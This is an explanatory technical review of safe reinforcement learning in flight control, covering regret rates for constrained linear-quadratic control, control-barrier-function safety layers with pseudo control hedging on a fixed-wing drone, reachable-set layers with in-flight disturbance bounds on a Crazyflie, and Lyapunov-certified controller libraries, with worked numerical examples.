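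Earlier work had proved that regret need not grow faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, extended this result to stronger comparison controllers and to disturbances with no maximum size. They also proved a rate of √T when the disturbances are large compared with the distance between the limits. In a sequel with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) proved the √T rate for both large and small disturbances, measuring regret against linear controllers that adjust their commands at the limits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after a million steps would be 10,000 at the T^(2/3) rate and 1,000 at the √T rate.

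The slower rate comes from a trade-off between exploring and leaving a safety margin. Suppose the controller explores for n steps, with a performance loss of about 1 at each. Its estimates of a and b are then off by about 1/√n. To be safe despite this error, it has to leave a margin of about the same size, which adds a loss of about 1/√n at each remaining step. With a million steps in total, the best choice is about n = 10,000. The loss from exploring is then about 10,000, and the margin adds about the same amount, at 0.01 per step.

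No method can beat √T in general even without constraints, so in this setting the constraints do not worsen the rate, and they can even help the controller learn. Data from a controller that always uses u = −Kx cannot determine a and b separately, for the same reason that an elevator moving in strict proportion to the motion reveals too little. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and K = 1. Apart from the disturbance, the next state is then always half the current one, so every pair with a − b = 0.5 fits the data. If x = 4 and the upper limit on the next state is 1.5, the usual command of −4 would lead to 2, so the controller has to use −5 instead. This gives a second equation, 4a − 5b = 1.5, and only the true pair satisfies both.

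When disturbances often push the system towards a limit, the safety corrections supply varied input, and the error keeps shrinking as 1/√t. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". When the disturbances are small, corrections are rare and the controller learns little from them. But the problem is then almost unconstrained, and the sequel shows that a short period of deliberate exploration is enough.

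### How well an aircraft near trim fits

In trimmed flight the forces on the aircraft balance, and small departures from that state follow nearly linear equations. Using the elevator to hold the pitch rate near zero roughly matches the one-dimensional problem, with x as the pitch rate, u as the elevator movement from trim, and gusts as the disturbance. The controller on the real Citation also used a linear model and quadratic costs.

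The theory fits less well for the limits that matter most. It assumes that a single command can bring the expected state back within its limits, but the elevator needs two steps to affect the angle of attack. Schiffer and Janson point out that one step may not be enough in systems with several states, and they leave open whether √T is then achievable for every kind of disturbance. Near the stall, the aircraft is also no longer linear. Gusts tend to last for many time steps, while the theory treats each disturbance as independent of the last.

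Free exploration is probably of little use to an airliner. It requires the aircraft to reach its limits in a fixed share of steps, and an aircraft in cruise rarely does. Its controller would have to explore deliberately, as the Citation's did. Free exploration is more relevant to a damaged aircraft with a much smaller envelope, but the assumption that a and b stay constant may fail in that case.

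Schiffer and Janson also assume known ranges for a and b and a starting controller that is already safe. Their rates hold only for sufficiently long runs. One step in the 2025 proof assumes the estimates are accurate to within 1/(log T)⁴⁶, which is less than 10⁻⁵² for a million steps. Proofs of this kind often use far stricter conditions than the method needs in practice, but the theorem does not show how much a controller would lose in a 100-second trial.

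## A learning add-on for a fixed-wing drone that accounts for its safety layer

The learners on the Citation and the Crazyflie had to fly the aircraft themselves. A learner can also work alongside a conventional controller that does the flying, and only compensate for errors in that controller's model. In September 2026, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues described such an add-on for a small fixed-wing drone in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*. Their learner adjusts whenever the drone's motion differs from the model's prediction. A safety layer also causes such differences, so the team removes its effect from the learner's error signal. So far they have shown the result in one simulated flight.

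### A controller, a learner and a filter

The baseline controller uses *dynamic inversion*. It calculates the required angular acceleration, then uses a model of the drone to find the control movements that should produce it. If each degree of aileron in the model produces a roll acceleration of 10°/s², the controller moves the ailerons 2° to get 20°/s². If the real ailerons are half as effective, the drone's roll acceleration is only 10°/s².

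The learner keeps 12 estimates of such errors. Each of the three axes has one estimate for an unexpected constant acceleration and three for the unexpected effects of the ailerons, elevator and rudder. The baseline controller's command includes a term that cancels the estimated errors. A neural network sets how fast each estimate rises or falls but never moves a control surface directly.

Raguse and colleagues trained this network before flight, using PPO for 130 million steps on simulated drones with randomly varied aerodynamics. At 0.02 seconds per step, that would be about a month of flying. In flight the network stays fixed and only the 12 estimates change, following the update rule learned in simulation. The drone makes no exploratory inputs.

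Conventional adaptive controllers update similar estimates with a fixed formula, and the proofs behind them typically assume that the unknown quantities change slowly. The main argument for using reinforcement learning here is that a trained rule might handle faster changes.

Both kinds of rule need persistent excitation. If the ailerons stay at 2° and the roll acceleration is 10°/s² too low, the cause could be a constant rolling moment or ailerons at half strength. Either explanation gives the right correction at 2°, but if the ailerons are at half strength and move to −2°, the correction for a constant moment is wrong by 20°/s².

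The last component is a safety layer, which enforces five limits: 30° of bank, 30° of pitch, and rates of 100° per second in roll, 60° per second in pitch and 50° per second in yaw. It does not limit angle of attack, speed or load factor, so the drone could stall without breaking any of the five limits. Raguse and colleagues assume that another controller keeps those three quantities within bounds.

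### Control barrier functions

The safety layer is built on *control barrier functions*, which turn a limit into a rule about how fast the aircraft may approach it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a bank angle φ that must stay below 30°, a simple choice is

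h = 30 − φ

A rule that never let h fall would keep the drone safe, but it would also stop it from banking any further. A control barrier function lets h fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The designer chooses γ. With γ = 3 per second, the drone may roll towards the limit at up to 30° per second when its bank is 20°, at up to 6° per second when it is 28°, and not at all when it is 30°. As long as the drone obeys this rule, h cannot drop below zero, so the safe set is forward invariant. If a gust pushes the bank to 32°, h is −2 and the drone must roll back at 6° per second or more.

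The ailerons do not set the roll rate directly, however. They set the roll acceleration, which changes the roll rate a moment later. The solution is to apply the rule twice. With p as the roll rate, the unused part of the permitted roll rate becomes a second barrier function:

ψ = 3(30 − φ) − p

Requiring ψ to fall no faster than 5ψ gives a limit on the roll acceleration, which the ailerons do control:

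roll acceleration ≤ 15(30 − φ) − 8p

Suppose the bank is 25° and the drone is rolling further at 10° per second. That is less than the permitted 15° per second, but the limit on acceleration is 75 − 80 = −5°/s², so the roll already has to slow down. At 10°/s² per degree, the ailerons must be at −0.5° or lower. If the controller proposes +2°, the layer looks for the command δ that

minimises ½(δ − 2)² while keeping 10δ ≤ −5

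The answer is −0.5°. If the drone follows the limit exactly from then on, its bank reaches 29.6° after one second and approaches 30° without crossing it. The optimisation is the same kind as in Dalal and colleagues' layer, but the barrier function gives a limit that tightens early enough to keep the bank below 30°. Raguse and colleagues use 30² − φ² for h, which covers banks to the left and right, and solve for three control surfaces and five limits together.

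The rule can require the drone to slow its roll faster than the ailerons allow. With its wings level and a roll rate of 90° per second, the drone would have to slow its roll by 270°/s². If the ailerons can manage only 200°/s², the optimisation has no solution, even though the drone could stop rolling at about 20° of bank. A smaller γ would avoid this by limiting the roll rate sooner. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where a solution exists. Raguse and colleagues' optimisation has no fallback for such cases, whereas the Crazyflie's layer softened its limits.

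These layers also account only for the present moment. *Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2026) calls them myopic for this reason and proposes a controller that plans ahead.

### Different proposals, same motion

In the bank example, the layer would also replace a proposal of 0° or +5° with −0.5°. As on the Crazyflie, the learner cannot use the result to tell the proposals apart. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this *action aliasing*.

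With several control surfaces, the learner loses only part of the information. If the ailerons and rudder both affect roll, the layer removes the part of the proposal that would break the limit but keeps the part that trades one surface against the other. Gros and colleagues show that the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, likewise keeps only the part that the limit does not block.

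Aliasing affects an actor-critic learner through its critic. A perfect critic would assign the same value to every proposal that leads to the same executed action, so the actor would get no signal to move towards the safe ones. In a simulated quadrotor example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, the actor's proposals never reached the safe set. An inaccurate critic can do better, because its errors may happen to move the actor towards safe proposals.

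A more immediate problem is that the drone's add-on responds to the layer's changes as if the ailerons were weak. When the layer replaces +2° with −0.5°, the drone rolls less than the controller intended, so the learner increases its correction. The layer blocks that too, and the error keeps growing.

### Pseudo control hedging

The add-on has a *reference model*, which predicts how the drone should respond if the baseline controller's model is right. The learner's error is the difference between the real motion and this prediction. *Pseudo control hedging* changes the prediction to allow for the part of the command that the drone did not carry out. Engineers originally developed it for control surfaces that had reached their physical limits. ("Pseudo control" is the acceleration the controller asks for before converting it into control movements.)

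The amount to subtract from the predicted acceleration is

v = G (δ_proposed − δ_executed)

In the bank example this is 10 × 2.5 = 25°/s². The table follows the example for two steps of 0.1 seconds. It assumes the model is exact and the baseline controller outputs 20°/s² both times. It also assumes the learner attributes any error after the first step to an unknown rolling moment and tries to cancel it in the second.

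| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Roll acceleration after the layer's check | −5°/s² | −15.6°/s² |
| Real roll rate at the end | 9.5°/s | 7.9°/s |
| *Without hedging* | | |
| Proposed roll acceleration | 20°/s² | 45°/s² |
| Predicted roll rate | 12°/s | 14°/s |
| Learner's error | −2.5°/s | −6.1°/s |
| *With hedging* | | |
| Proposed roll acceleration | 20°/s² | 20°/s² |
| Predicted roll rate | 9.5°/s | 7.9°/s |
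| Learner's error | 0 | 0 |

The drone flies the same way in both cases because the layer determines its motion. The difference appears when the drone has to roll back. If the baseline controller commands −20°/s², the learner without hedging still adds its correction of 25°/s², so the proposal becomes +5°/s², which is towards the limit.

Hedging leaves real model errors visible. If an unknown moment reduced the roll acceleration by another 4°/s², the roll rate after the first step would be 9.1° per second instead of 9.5°. The learner's error would be −0.4° per second, exactly the effect of that moment.

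With hedging, actions of +2° and +5° still produce the same motion, so action aliasing remains, but there is no error to drive the learner toward larger actions. The drawback is that the learner never learns where the limits are, so the safety layer has to stay on. Hedging also suits this learner because the learner's goal is to match a prediction. A learner rewarded for following the original command would still lose reward whenever the layer intervened.

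### One simulated flight

Raguse and colleagues tested the design on a simulated drone whose aerodynamics differed from the controller's model, though they do not say how large the differences were. The drone started at 500 metres and 30 metres per second. It had to turn 100° at 30 seconds, begin climbing to 750 metres at 35 seconds, speed up to 40 metres per second at 50 seconds, and turn back at 60 seconds.

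| Controller | Tracking | Limits and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | Good in bank and yaw rate, inaccurate in pitch | Exceeded the bank limit |
| Learner and safety layer, with hedging | Accurate except when the layer intervened | Stayed within the limits |
| Learner and safety layer, without hedging | Not described | Estimates grew until they reached their permitted maximum |

The paper presents its results as plots, without average tracking errors or counts of limit crossings. The plots support the claim that hedging stops the estimates from growing, as expected from the arithmetic above. Raguse and colleagues warn that this growth could make the drone less stable, but they do not report a loss of control. They do not say whether they retrained the network for the flight without hedging. If they didn't, some of the difference could come from using the network in conditions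 it wasn't trained for.

The flight provides less evidence about whether the layer can catch a learner's mistakes, because the layer intervened mainly at about 35 and 65 seconds, when the guidance system had commanded attitudes beyond the limits. Capping the commanded bank and pitch at 30° might have removed much of the need for a safety layer.

Two comparisons are also missing. A flight with the baseline controller and the layer but no learner would show how much the learner contributed. A flight with a conventional adaptive controller would test the main reason for using reinforcement learning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes earlier use of the same safety method, control barrier functions, on a real aircraft, the VISTA F-16 research jet.

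### Two ways to tell the learner about the layer

Hedging hides the safety layer's corrections from the learner. Raguse and colleagues contrast it with two methods that use those corrections in training as an alternative to penalising interventions.

One option is to learn the earlier corrections. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) train a second neural network to predict the total correction the layer has made so far in each state, and add its output to the learner's proposal. In the bank example, this network would learn to add −2.5°. The next proposal would then be −0.5°, leaving the layer nothing to correct. Feith's imitation training had a similar purpose but changed the actor itself.

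This method needs a rough model of the system, a safe set that the layer can enforce, and repeated episodes to retrain the network. It also needs a bound on the model's error. Cheng and colleagues get this bound from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an error range with each estimate, so their guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

In a test on a simulated pendulum, the model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum still stayed within its limits throughout training, and by the end the layer no longer intervened. In a car-following task, the layer prevented all collisions, even though one of the two learning algorithms failed to learn to drive well. Almost every trial without the layer had collisions.

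The other method is to differentiate through the layer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) treat the layer as the last stage of the policy. Training calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action, and uses this to adjust the policy. The critic rates executed actions, so an abrupt correction no longer looks like an abrupt change in the vehicle's dynamics. Emam and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' second network only approximates the corrections, so its errors could mislead the learner.

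Differentiating through the safety layer requires a barrier function and a model of how the controls act, again with a Gaussian process for the unknown part. Each training update also requires solving many optimisations, although in operation the layer still solves only one per step. The benefit depended on the task. A simulated wheeled robot avoiding round obstacles learned only slightly faster than with an ordinary layer, but the improvement was large in car following, where the layer could brake or accelerate sharply.

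Aliasing can still make this method fail. In the bank example, raising the proposal from 2° to 3° leaves the executed action at −0.5°, so the calculated effect is zero. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that training can then get stuck indefinitely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, several learners that differentiated through the layer failed to converge. Adding a term for the distance between the proposed and executed actions fixed this, and the best versions then matched or beat learners that treated the layer as part of the environment and were penalized for interventions. They took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

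Emam and colleagues also found a benefit in leaving some of the layer's effects out of the learning. A learner that took the layer fully into account gave low values to places near the training obstacles, even after the obstacles had moved. In 200 new layouts, the wheeled robot reached its goal in 17% of cases with this learner, and in 63% when the learner left the layer out of its estimate of future rewards. Hedging might offer a similar advantage if a drone's limits change after training, but Raguse and colleagues did not test this.

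### When the layer's model is wrong

The safety layer has to predict the drone's angular acceleration, which requires the drone's moments of inertia, its aerodynamics and the effect of each control surface, as well as accurate measurements of its motion. The layer does not use the learner's 12 estimates, so errors in them cannot make it wrong in the way that a shared model could make Feith's layer wrong. But the layer and the baseline controller share the same original model.

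A moderate error weakens the guarantee gradually. If the drone in the bank example accelerated towards the limit 30°/s² faster than predicted, it could overshoot by up to 30/15 = 2°. The overshoot stays small because the rule requires a stronger correction the further the drone goes past the limit. Ames and colleagues point out this tendency to return to the safe set, and Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyse how the method performs when the model is wrong.

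Raguse and colleagues reduce the overshoot with a *disturbance observer*, which estimates the difference between the real and predicted accelerations. The layer adds this estimate to its model and keeps a margin for the remaining error. They prove that this error shrinks to at most the disturbance's fastest rate of change divided by the observer's gain. If the disturbance changes by at most 20°/s² each second and the gain is 10 per second, the error settles within 2°/s². A surface that jams or breaks off changes the disturbance almost instantly, exceeding the assumed maximum rate. With the same gain, the observer's estimate would capture 90% of a single jump in about a quarter of a second, but the guarantee might not hold in the meantime.

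An error in control effectiveness is harder to handle because the disturbance depends on the command the layer is about to choose. Suppose the ailerons start at neutral and the layer must produce a roll acceleration of −5°/s². Its model predicts 10°/s² per degree of aileron, and the observer's disturbance estimate becomes accurate after each command.

| Real effect of 1° of aileron | Commands the layer chooses | Resulting roll acceleration |
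|---|---|---|
| 5°/s² | −0.5°, −0.75°, −0.88°, … | −2.5, −3.75, −4.4°/s², … |
| −10°/s² | −0.5°, −1.5°, −3.5°, … | +5, +15, +35°/s², … |

With ailerons at half strength, the layer brakes too weakly at first but settles on the correct command of −1°. If the model's sign is wrong, every correction pushes the drone harder towards the limit. This layer's model is built before the flight, so sensor noise cannot reverse its sign, which is probably what happened on the Citation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a mismatched model can make the direction of corrections inconsistent, and proposes learning directly how each action affects safety.

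## Loosening the safety limits as the drone learns: the canyon flights

A safety layer whose wind allowance is fixed before the flight has to cover the worst wind the aircraft might meet, which makes it conservative on calmer days. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (August 2026), Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues described a layer that adjusts its allowance in flight. They flew a small drone through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory. In the narrow part, the layer approved about 25% of the learner's commands with a fixed allowance and about 63% with the adjusted one.

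### Every state the drone might reach

The drone was a Crazyflie 2.1. Its onboard electronics held the roll and pitch angles, while a separate computer commanded those angles and the total thrust. The computer's model has six states, three for position and three for velocity:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

Here u is the command and w is the *disturbance*, which covers everything the model leaves out, including air that bounces back off the canyon walls. After each step, the computer can calculate w by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state. Before the step, it has only a bound on w, so it predicts a region instead of a point. All the states the drone might pass through in the next N steps form its *forward reachable set*.

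A grid of cells grows too quickly with the number of states, so Hadjiloizou and colleagues describe the region with *zonotopes* instead. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of arrows g₁, g₂ and so on, called generators. It contains every point

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + …

where each ξ lies between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, two generators that point in different directions make a parallelogram. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, give the update rules. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix means multiplying its centre and each generator, and adding an independent uncertainty only appends new generators to the list.

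An invented example with only sideways motion shows one update. Let p be the drone's position in centimetres, measured towards a wall, and v its speed in centimetres per second. With steps of 0.1 seconds,

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The drone starts at p = 0 with v = 20, and the wall is 6 cm away. The learner proposes gentle braking, u = −5, which the layer assumes will continue. The initial bound allows any w from −6 to 6.

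After one step, the centre is (2, 15) and the only generator is (0, 6). The position is certain, but the speed could be anywhere from 9 to 21. The next update has three parts:

- The centre moves to (2 + 1.5, 15 − 5) = (3.5, 10).
- The generator (0, 6) becomes (0.6, 6), because a drone moving 6 cm/s faster gets 0.6 cm further.
- The new disturbance adds another generator, (0, 6).

The result is a parallelogram with corners at (2.9, −2), (2.9, 10), (4.1, 10) and (4.1, 22). One more update gives positions from 2.7 to 6.3 cm, which overlap the wall, so the layer rejects the command. If the bound on w were ±1, every generator would be a sixth as long, and the positions would run from 4.2 to 4.8 cm, clear of the wall.

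### Two checks on each command

A command has to pass two checks. The reachable set must not touch an obstacle, and it must lie inside the *backward reachable set* of the current state, which contains the states from which the drone can return to its current state. Like SHERPA's backups, the second check guards against states that are within the limits but from which the drone cannot recover. Hadjiloizou and colleagues reason that if the drone takes off from a safe state and can always return to the previous one, it never reaches such a state.

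If a command fails either check, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) flies that step instead and the learner skips its training update. The LQR is a fixed controller based on the model without disturbances. Its commands are a sensible replacement, but they are not proven safe because the layer does not check them.

The published formulas also leave the second check in doubt. No controller can guarantee an exact return to a single state when an unknown disturbance acts at every step. Yang and Ozay's formula therefore shrinks the target by the range of the disturbance, which leaves nothing of a target that is nearly a point. Hadjiloizou and colleagues use such a target, so no command could pass under that formula. However, their paper gives a different definition, which enlarges the target and requires only that *some* disturbance would bring the drone back. Many commands passed in flight, so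 the program probably used this weaker test or a larger target. The wall check does not have this problem.

### Refining the bound

During the flight, the computer records states, commands and disturbances and uses them to train a linear regression model. The model takes the last N steps and predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the disturbance over the next N. The new bound runs from μ − 3σ to μ + 3σ.

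The bound can therefore move as well as shrink. If a steady draught adds 2 cm/s per step with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound runs from 1.1 to 2.9 cm/s. A fixed bound would also have to cover the same draught from the opposite direction.

### Through the canyon

The drone flew towards a series of goals, 10 cm apart before the canyon and 5 cm apart inside it. It received each new goal once at least ten seconds had passed and it had settled near the previous one. Hadjiloizou and colleagues made five flights with the refined bound and five with a fixed worst-case bound, keeping the rest of the system the same.

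| Bound on the disturbance | Commands judged safe in the narrow part | Pattern of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 24.99% | Long unbroken runs |
| Refined in flight | 63.1% | Scattered |

Hadjiloizou and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing the area into 2 cm squares, finding the share of safe commands in each square the drone visited, and averaging those shares. A square that the drone crossed once counts as much as one where it hovered for ten seconds, so the figures are not shares of flying time.

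The improvement also depends on how pessimistic the fixed bound was. It measures freedom rather than safety, so a bound of zero would probably have scored even higher. A test of safety would count how often the real disturbance fell outside the predicted bound. Hadjiloizou and colleagues judge from their plots that the predictions captured the disturbance well enough, but they report neither this count nor the number of collisions. They also don't report computing times, although the system ran during flight at 50 steps a second.

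The flights also don't show that the learner ended up flying better, which Hadjiloizou and colleagues leave to future work. Their learner is a neural network trained to reproduce the LQR's commands, so it has little to discover by exploring. It also discards the data from when the safety layer intervenes, even though the LQR's command is then exactly what the network should have output. Feith's actor did train on such corrections.

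A fixed bound does not always slow learning. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022), a simulated quadrotor learned to follow a path under a layer that also used reachable sets. It needed 400,000 training steps, as many as a learner with no constraints, and never broke a limit. A learner penalized for violations needed 2 million. A fixed bound probably slows learning most in places like the canyon, where the task keeps the drone close to the walls.

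### When the wind changes

The refined bound assumes that the next few steps will follow a pattern the regression has already learned and that the disturbance is roughly Gaussian. Hadjiloizou and colleagues call such disturbances "well-behaved" and say that a person suddenly pushing the drone would not count. They suggest adding statistics to handle gusts.

Even a Gaussian disturbance falls outside three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, or about once every seven seconds at 50 steps a second. A single disturbance outside that range rarely matters, because the reachable set assumes the worst disturbance at every step, but a lasting change in the wind is more dangerous.

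The bound can widen again. Suppose the regression uses ten steps, nine with no disturbance and the last with a gust that causes a disturbance of 6. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the range within three standard deviations of the mean is −4.8 to 6.0, which just includes the gust. But the regression predicts the next ten steps using weights fitted to earlier data, and if those data were calm, it may widen the bound too little. In the canyon, the disturbance generally grew as the walls closed in, so the regression had time to adjust.

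Widening the bound may also come too late. In the wall example, suppose the bound has shrunk to ±1 and the layer allows the gentle braking. A gust then adds 6 cm/s at every step. After the first step the drone is at 2 cm, moving at 21 cm/s. Even if the layer now has the exact strength of the gust and brakes as hard as the drone can, say by 12 cm/s per step, the drone passes 4.1 and 5.6 cm and hits the wall at the next step. Hard braking from the start would have stopped it at 4.4 cm. The real drone's steps are five times shorter, so it would lose less time, but the argument that it has been safe since takeoff has the same flaw, because each state was safe only under the bound in force at the time.

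### Checking the bound in flight

In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online* (2012), Gillula and Tomlin had already refined a disturbance bound in flight while a quadrotor learned to control its altitude. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) added a way to detect when the refined bound is wrong.

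The safety layer models flight as a game between the controller and the disturbance. For each state, it calculates a safety value V, which reflects how far inside the limits the controller can keep the drone under the worst disturbance within a bound. The learner may choose any command while V is positive, and the layer switches to the safest command when V reaches zero. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance separately for each state, so the bound can be wide near the floor and narrow higher up.

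The layer also compares each measured disturbance with the bound. If a measurement comes close to the bound, the layer shrinks the safe set to states where V is at least its current value. This works because the safest command can keep the drone inside any contour of V along which the bound holds everywhere, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor's altitude control. After a cautious first flight, the Gaussian process produced a bound that was too narrow in places. Five seconds into the second flight, the layer detected this and shrank the permitted region, and the drone stayed safe. The next estimate of the safe set lay between the first two. Another test started with a bound ten times smaller. The drone hit the ground twice without the check, but with it, the drone retreated to the state with the highest estimated safety until it had a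 better model.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested a change of wind by switching on a fan near the ground about 45 seconds into a flight. Without the check, the drone followed its commanded path into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch and kept away from the disturbed region. The drone had calmer air to move to in this test, but a drone deep in a canyon may not.

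These layers need far more computation. Recalculating V took about two seconds in Fisac and colleagues' experiment, with only altitude and vertical speed as states. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of states, and *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at fewer than six. The canyon drone's layer can handle six because it uses zonotopes, but it has no separate check on the disturbance bound. Adding one should be easy, since the computer already measures the disturbance at every step. When a measurement fell outside the prediction, the layer could go back to the original worst-case bound.

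### Bounds that forget

Some methods, including Feng and colleagues' adaptive layer, can only tighten their bounds. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the assumption that the unknown values are constant.

AL-Sunni and colleagues instead keep up to 250,000 candidate models and score each by its prediction errors over a short recent window. The layer allows only commands that satisfy a control barrier function under every model that scores close to the best. Once the window has moved past a change in the wind, data from before the change no longer affect the scores. In simulations with sudden wind reversals and an unknown payload, a quadrotor stayed safe and reached its goal from every starting point, while other adaptive and robust methods succeeded in 0% to 88% of cases. The team also flew a Crazyflie 2.1 in wind and with a swinging payload that it suddenly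 released.

The proof assumes that the retained models always include one at least as pessimistic as reality. Just after a sudden change in the wind, most of the window still reflects the old wind, so the layer may have dropped the model it now needs. Shortening the window involves the same trade-off as the forgetting factor on the Citation. Retaining more models increases the chance of including a suitable one, but it also makes the layer block more commands.

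*Online conformal prediction* adjusts the bound based on its past errors, without assuming that the disturbance is Gaussian. It guarantees how often the bound holds in the long run, according to *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), which extends the approach to predictions several steps ahead. But a long-run guarantee still allows the bound to fail repeatedly just after the wind changes, which is especially dangerous when the drone is close to a wall.

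## Letting the learner choose only among safe commands

Action aliasing, where a safety layer turns many proposed commands into the same command, can leave the learner with little to learn from. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* reports an extreme case from a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. In one run, the layer mapped 55% of the command range to a single command. The learned value then varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, and learning stalled.

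A designer can instead let the learner choose only safe commands. The hypersonic vehicle's mask did this by limiting the learner to viable actions calculated on a grid. Another option is a *controller library*, a fixed list of complete feedback controllers. The learner chooses which controller flies the aircraft at each moment, and the designer proves beforehand that every sequence of choices is safe.

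### A quantity that every controller shrinks

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, based such proofs on Lyapunov functions. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and this number falls as the system moves. If V falls under every controller in the library, the system approaches the target even when the learner chooses badly or at random.

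The test used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. The motor had to swing it back and forth to build up energy, so V was the energy the pendulum still needed. The learner picked a new controller every second, and trials timed out after 900 seconds.

| Controllers in the library | Success in first ten test trials | Longest test trial | Average time in last 1,000 test trials |
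|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 35.2 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant pushes left and right | 96% | Timed out | 19.8 s |
| Constant pushes only | 82.4% | Timed out | 19.5 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller | 50.4% | Timed out | 18.7 s |

The restricted learner never failed, but it ended up the slowest. The fastest way to swing the pendulum up includes pushing against its motion to turn it around sooner. This briefly removes energy, so the restricted library excludes that push.

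### Two stable controllers that fail together

The proof needs all the controllers to shrink the *same* function. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, give a pair of controllers that are stable separately but not together. The state consists of two errors, x₁ and x₂, which change at these rates:

| Controller | Rate of change of x₁ | Rate of change of x₂ |
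|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2x₁ − 2x₂ | x₁ − 0.2x₂ |
| B | −0.2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ − 0.2x₂ |

Under A, the function V_A = x₁² + 2x₂² falls by a third every second. Under B, V_B = 2x₁² + x₂² does the same. Now suppose the learner switches whenever one of the errors reaches zero:

| Moment | x₁ | x₂ | V_A | V_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with A in control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.1 s, switch to B | −1.13 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.57 |
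| 2.2 s, switch back to A | 0 | −1.28 | 3.29 | 1.65 |

Each controller shrinks its own function while it is in control, but the other controller's function grows by more. The error increases by 13% between switches and keeps growing.

If the 2 in each controller were 1.1 instead, both controllers would shrink x₁² + x₂² by at least 26% per second, so no order of switching could make that sum grow. The states where a shared V is at most some value ρ form a forward invariant set, because every controller makes V fall at the edge of the set and switching changes neither the state nor V.

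Controllers with separate functions can still be safe if the learner may switch between them only in certain places. Huang and colleagues allowed switches from controller A to controller B only near (0, −2), and from B to A only near (2, 0). They then found a pair of functions for which the value also drops at each switch, which proves stability outside a small region around the target. A learner using such a library would need a mask that blocks switches outside the permitted regions.

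### A quadcopter with 81 controllers

In April 2026, a team that includes Rastgoftar applied the library idea to a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), a *deep Q-network* (DQN) chooses among controllers with different gains. A DQN does Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

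The proof in this paper uses a separate Lyapunov function for each controller. The two-controller example shows that this does not establish the paper's conclusion that the quadcopter is safe under any sequence of choices.

In simulation, four methods of choosing controllers, including random choice, were each tested on 40 flights without breaking a limit. The trained DQN had an average reward of −1,873 with 27 switches per flight, while random choice had −2,353 with 987 switches, nearly one per time step. Part of the difference in reward comes from a penalty on switching. Forty flights without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

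The September sequel, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), repairs the proof. It uses one function, V = zᵀPz, where z contains 14 tracking errors and the same matrix P works for all 81 controllers. The set where V is at most ρ lies within the permitted tracking error limits, so the quadcopter stays within them whatever the DQN chooses.

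This certificate assumes that the model is exact and that the motors never reach their limits. It also covers only tracking errors, so it would not prevent a collision if the planned path led into a wall.

Tsai and colleagues trained the DQN in simulation and froze it before the tests, so it did not learn in flight. The certificate would also cover learning in flight, because it holds for any order of choices, but they did not test this.

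The quadcopter had 3.66 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of its target, at no more than 0.2 metres per second. One baseline used the library's middle controller throughout. The other was a DQN with a library of controllers that were each stable, but for which the same calculation found no shared P. In the table, "safe" means that the quadcopter did not descend too low, drift too far or tilt more than 60°.

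| Condition | Fixed controller: safe / on time | DQN with shared P: safe / on time | DQN without shared P: safe / on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model, no wind | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
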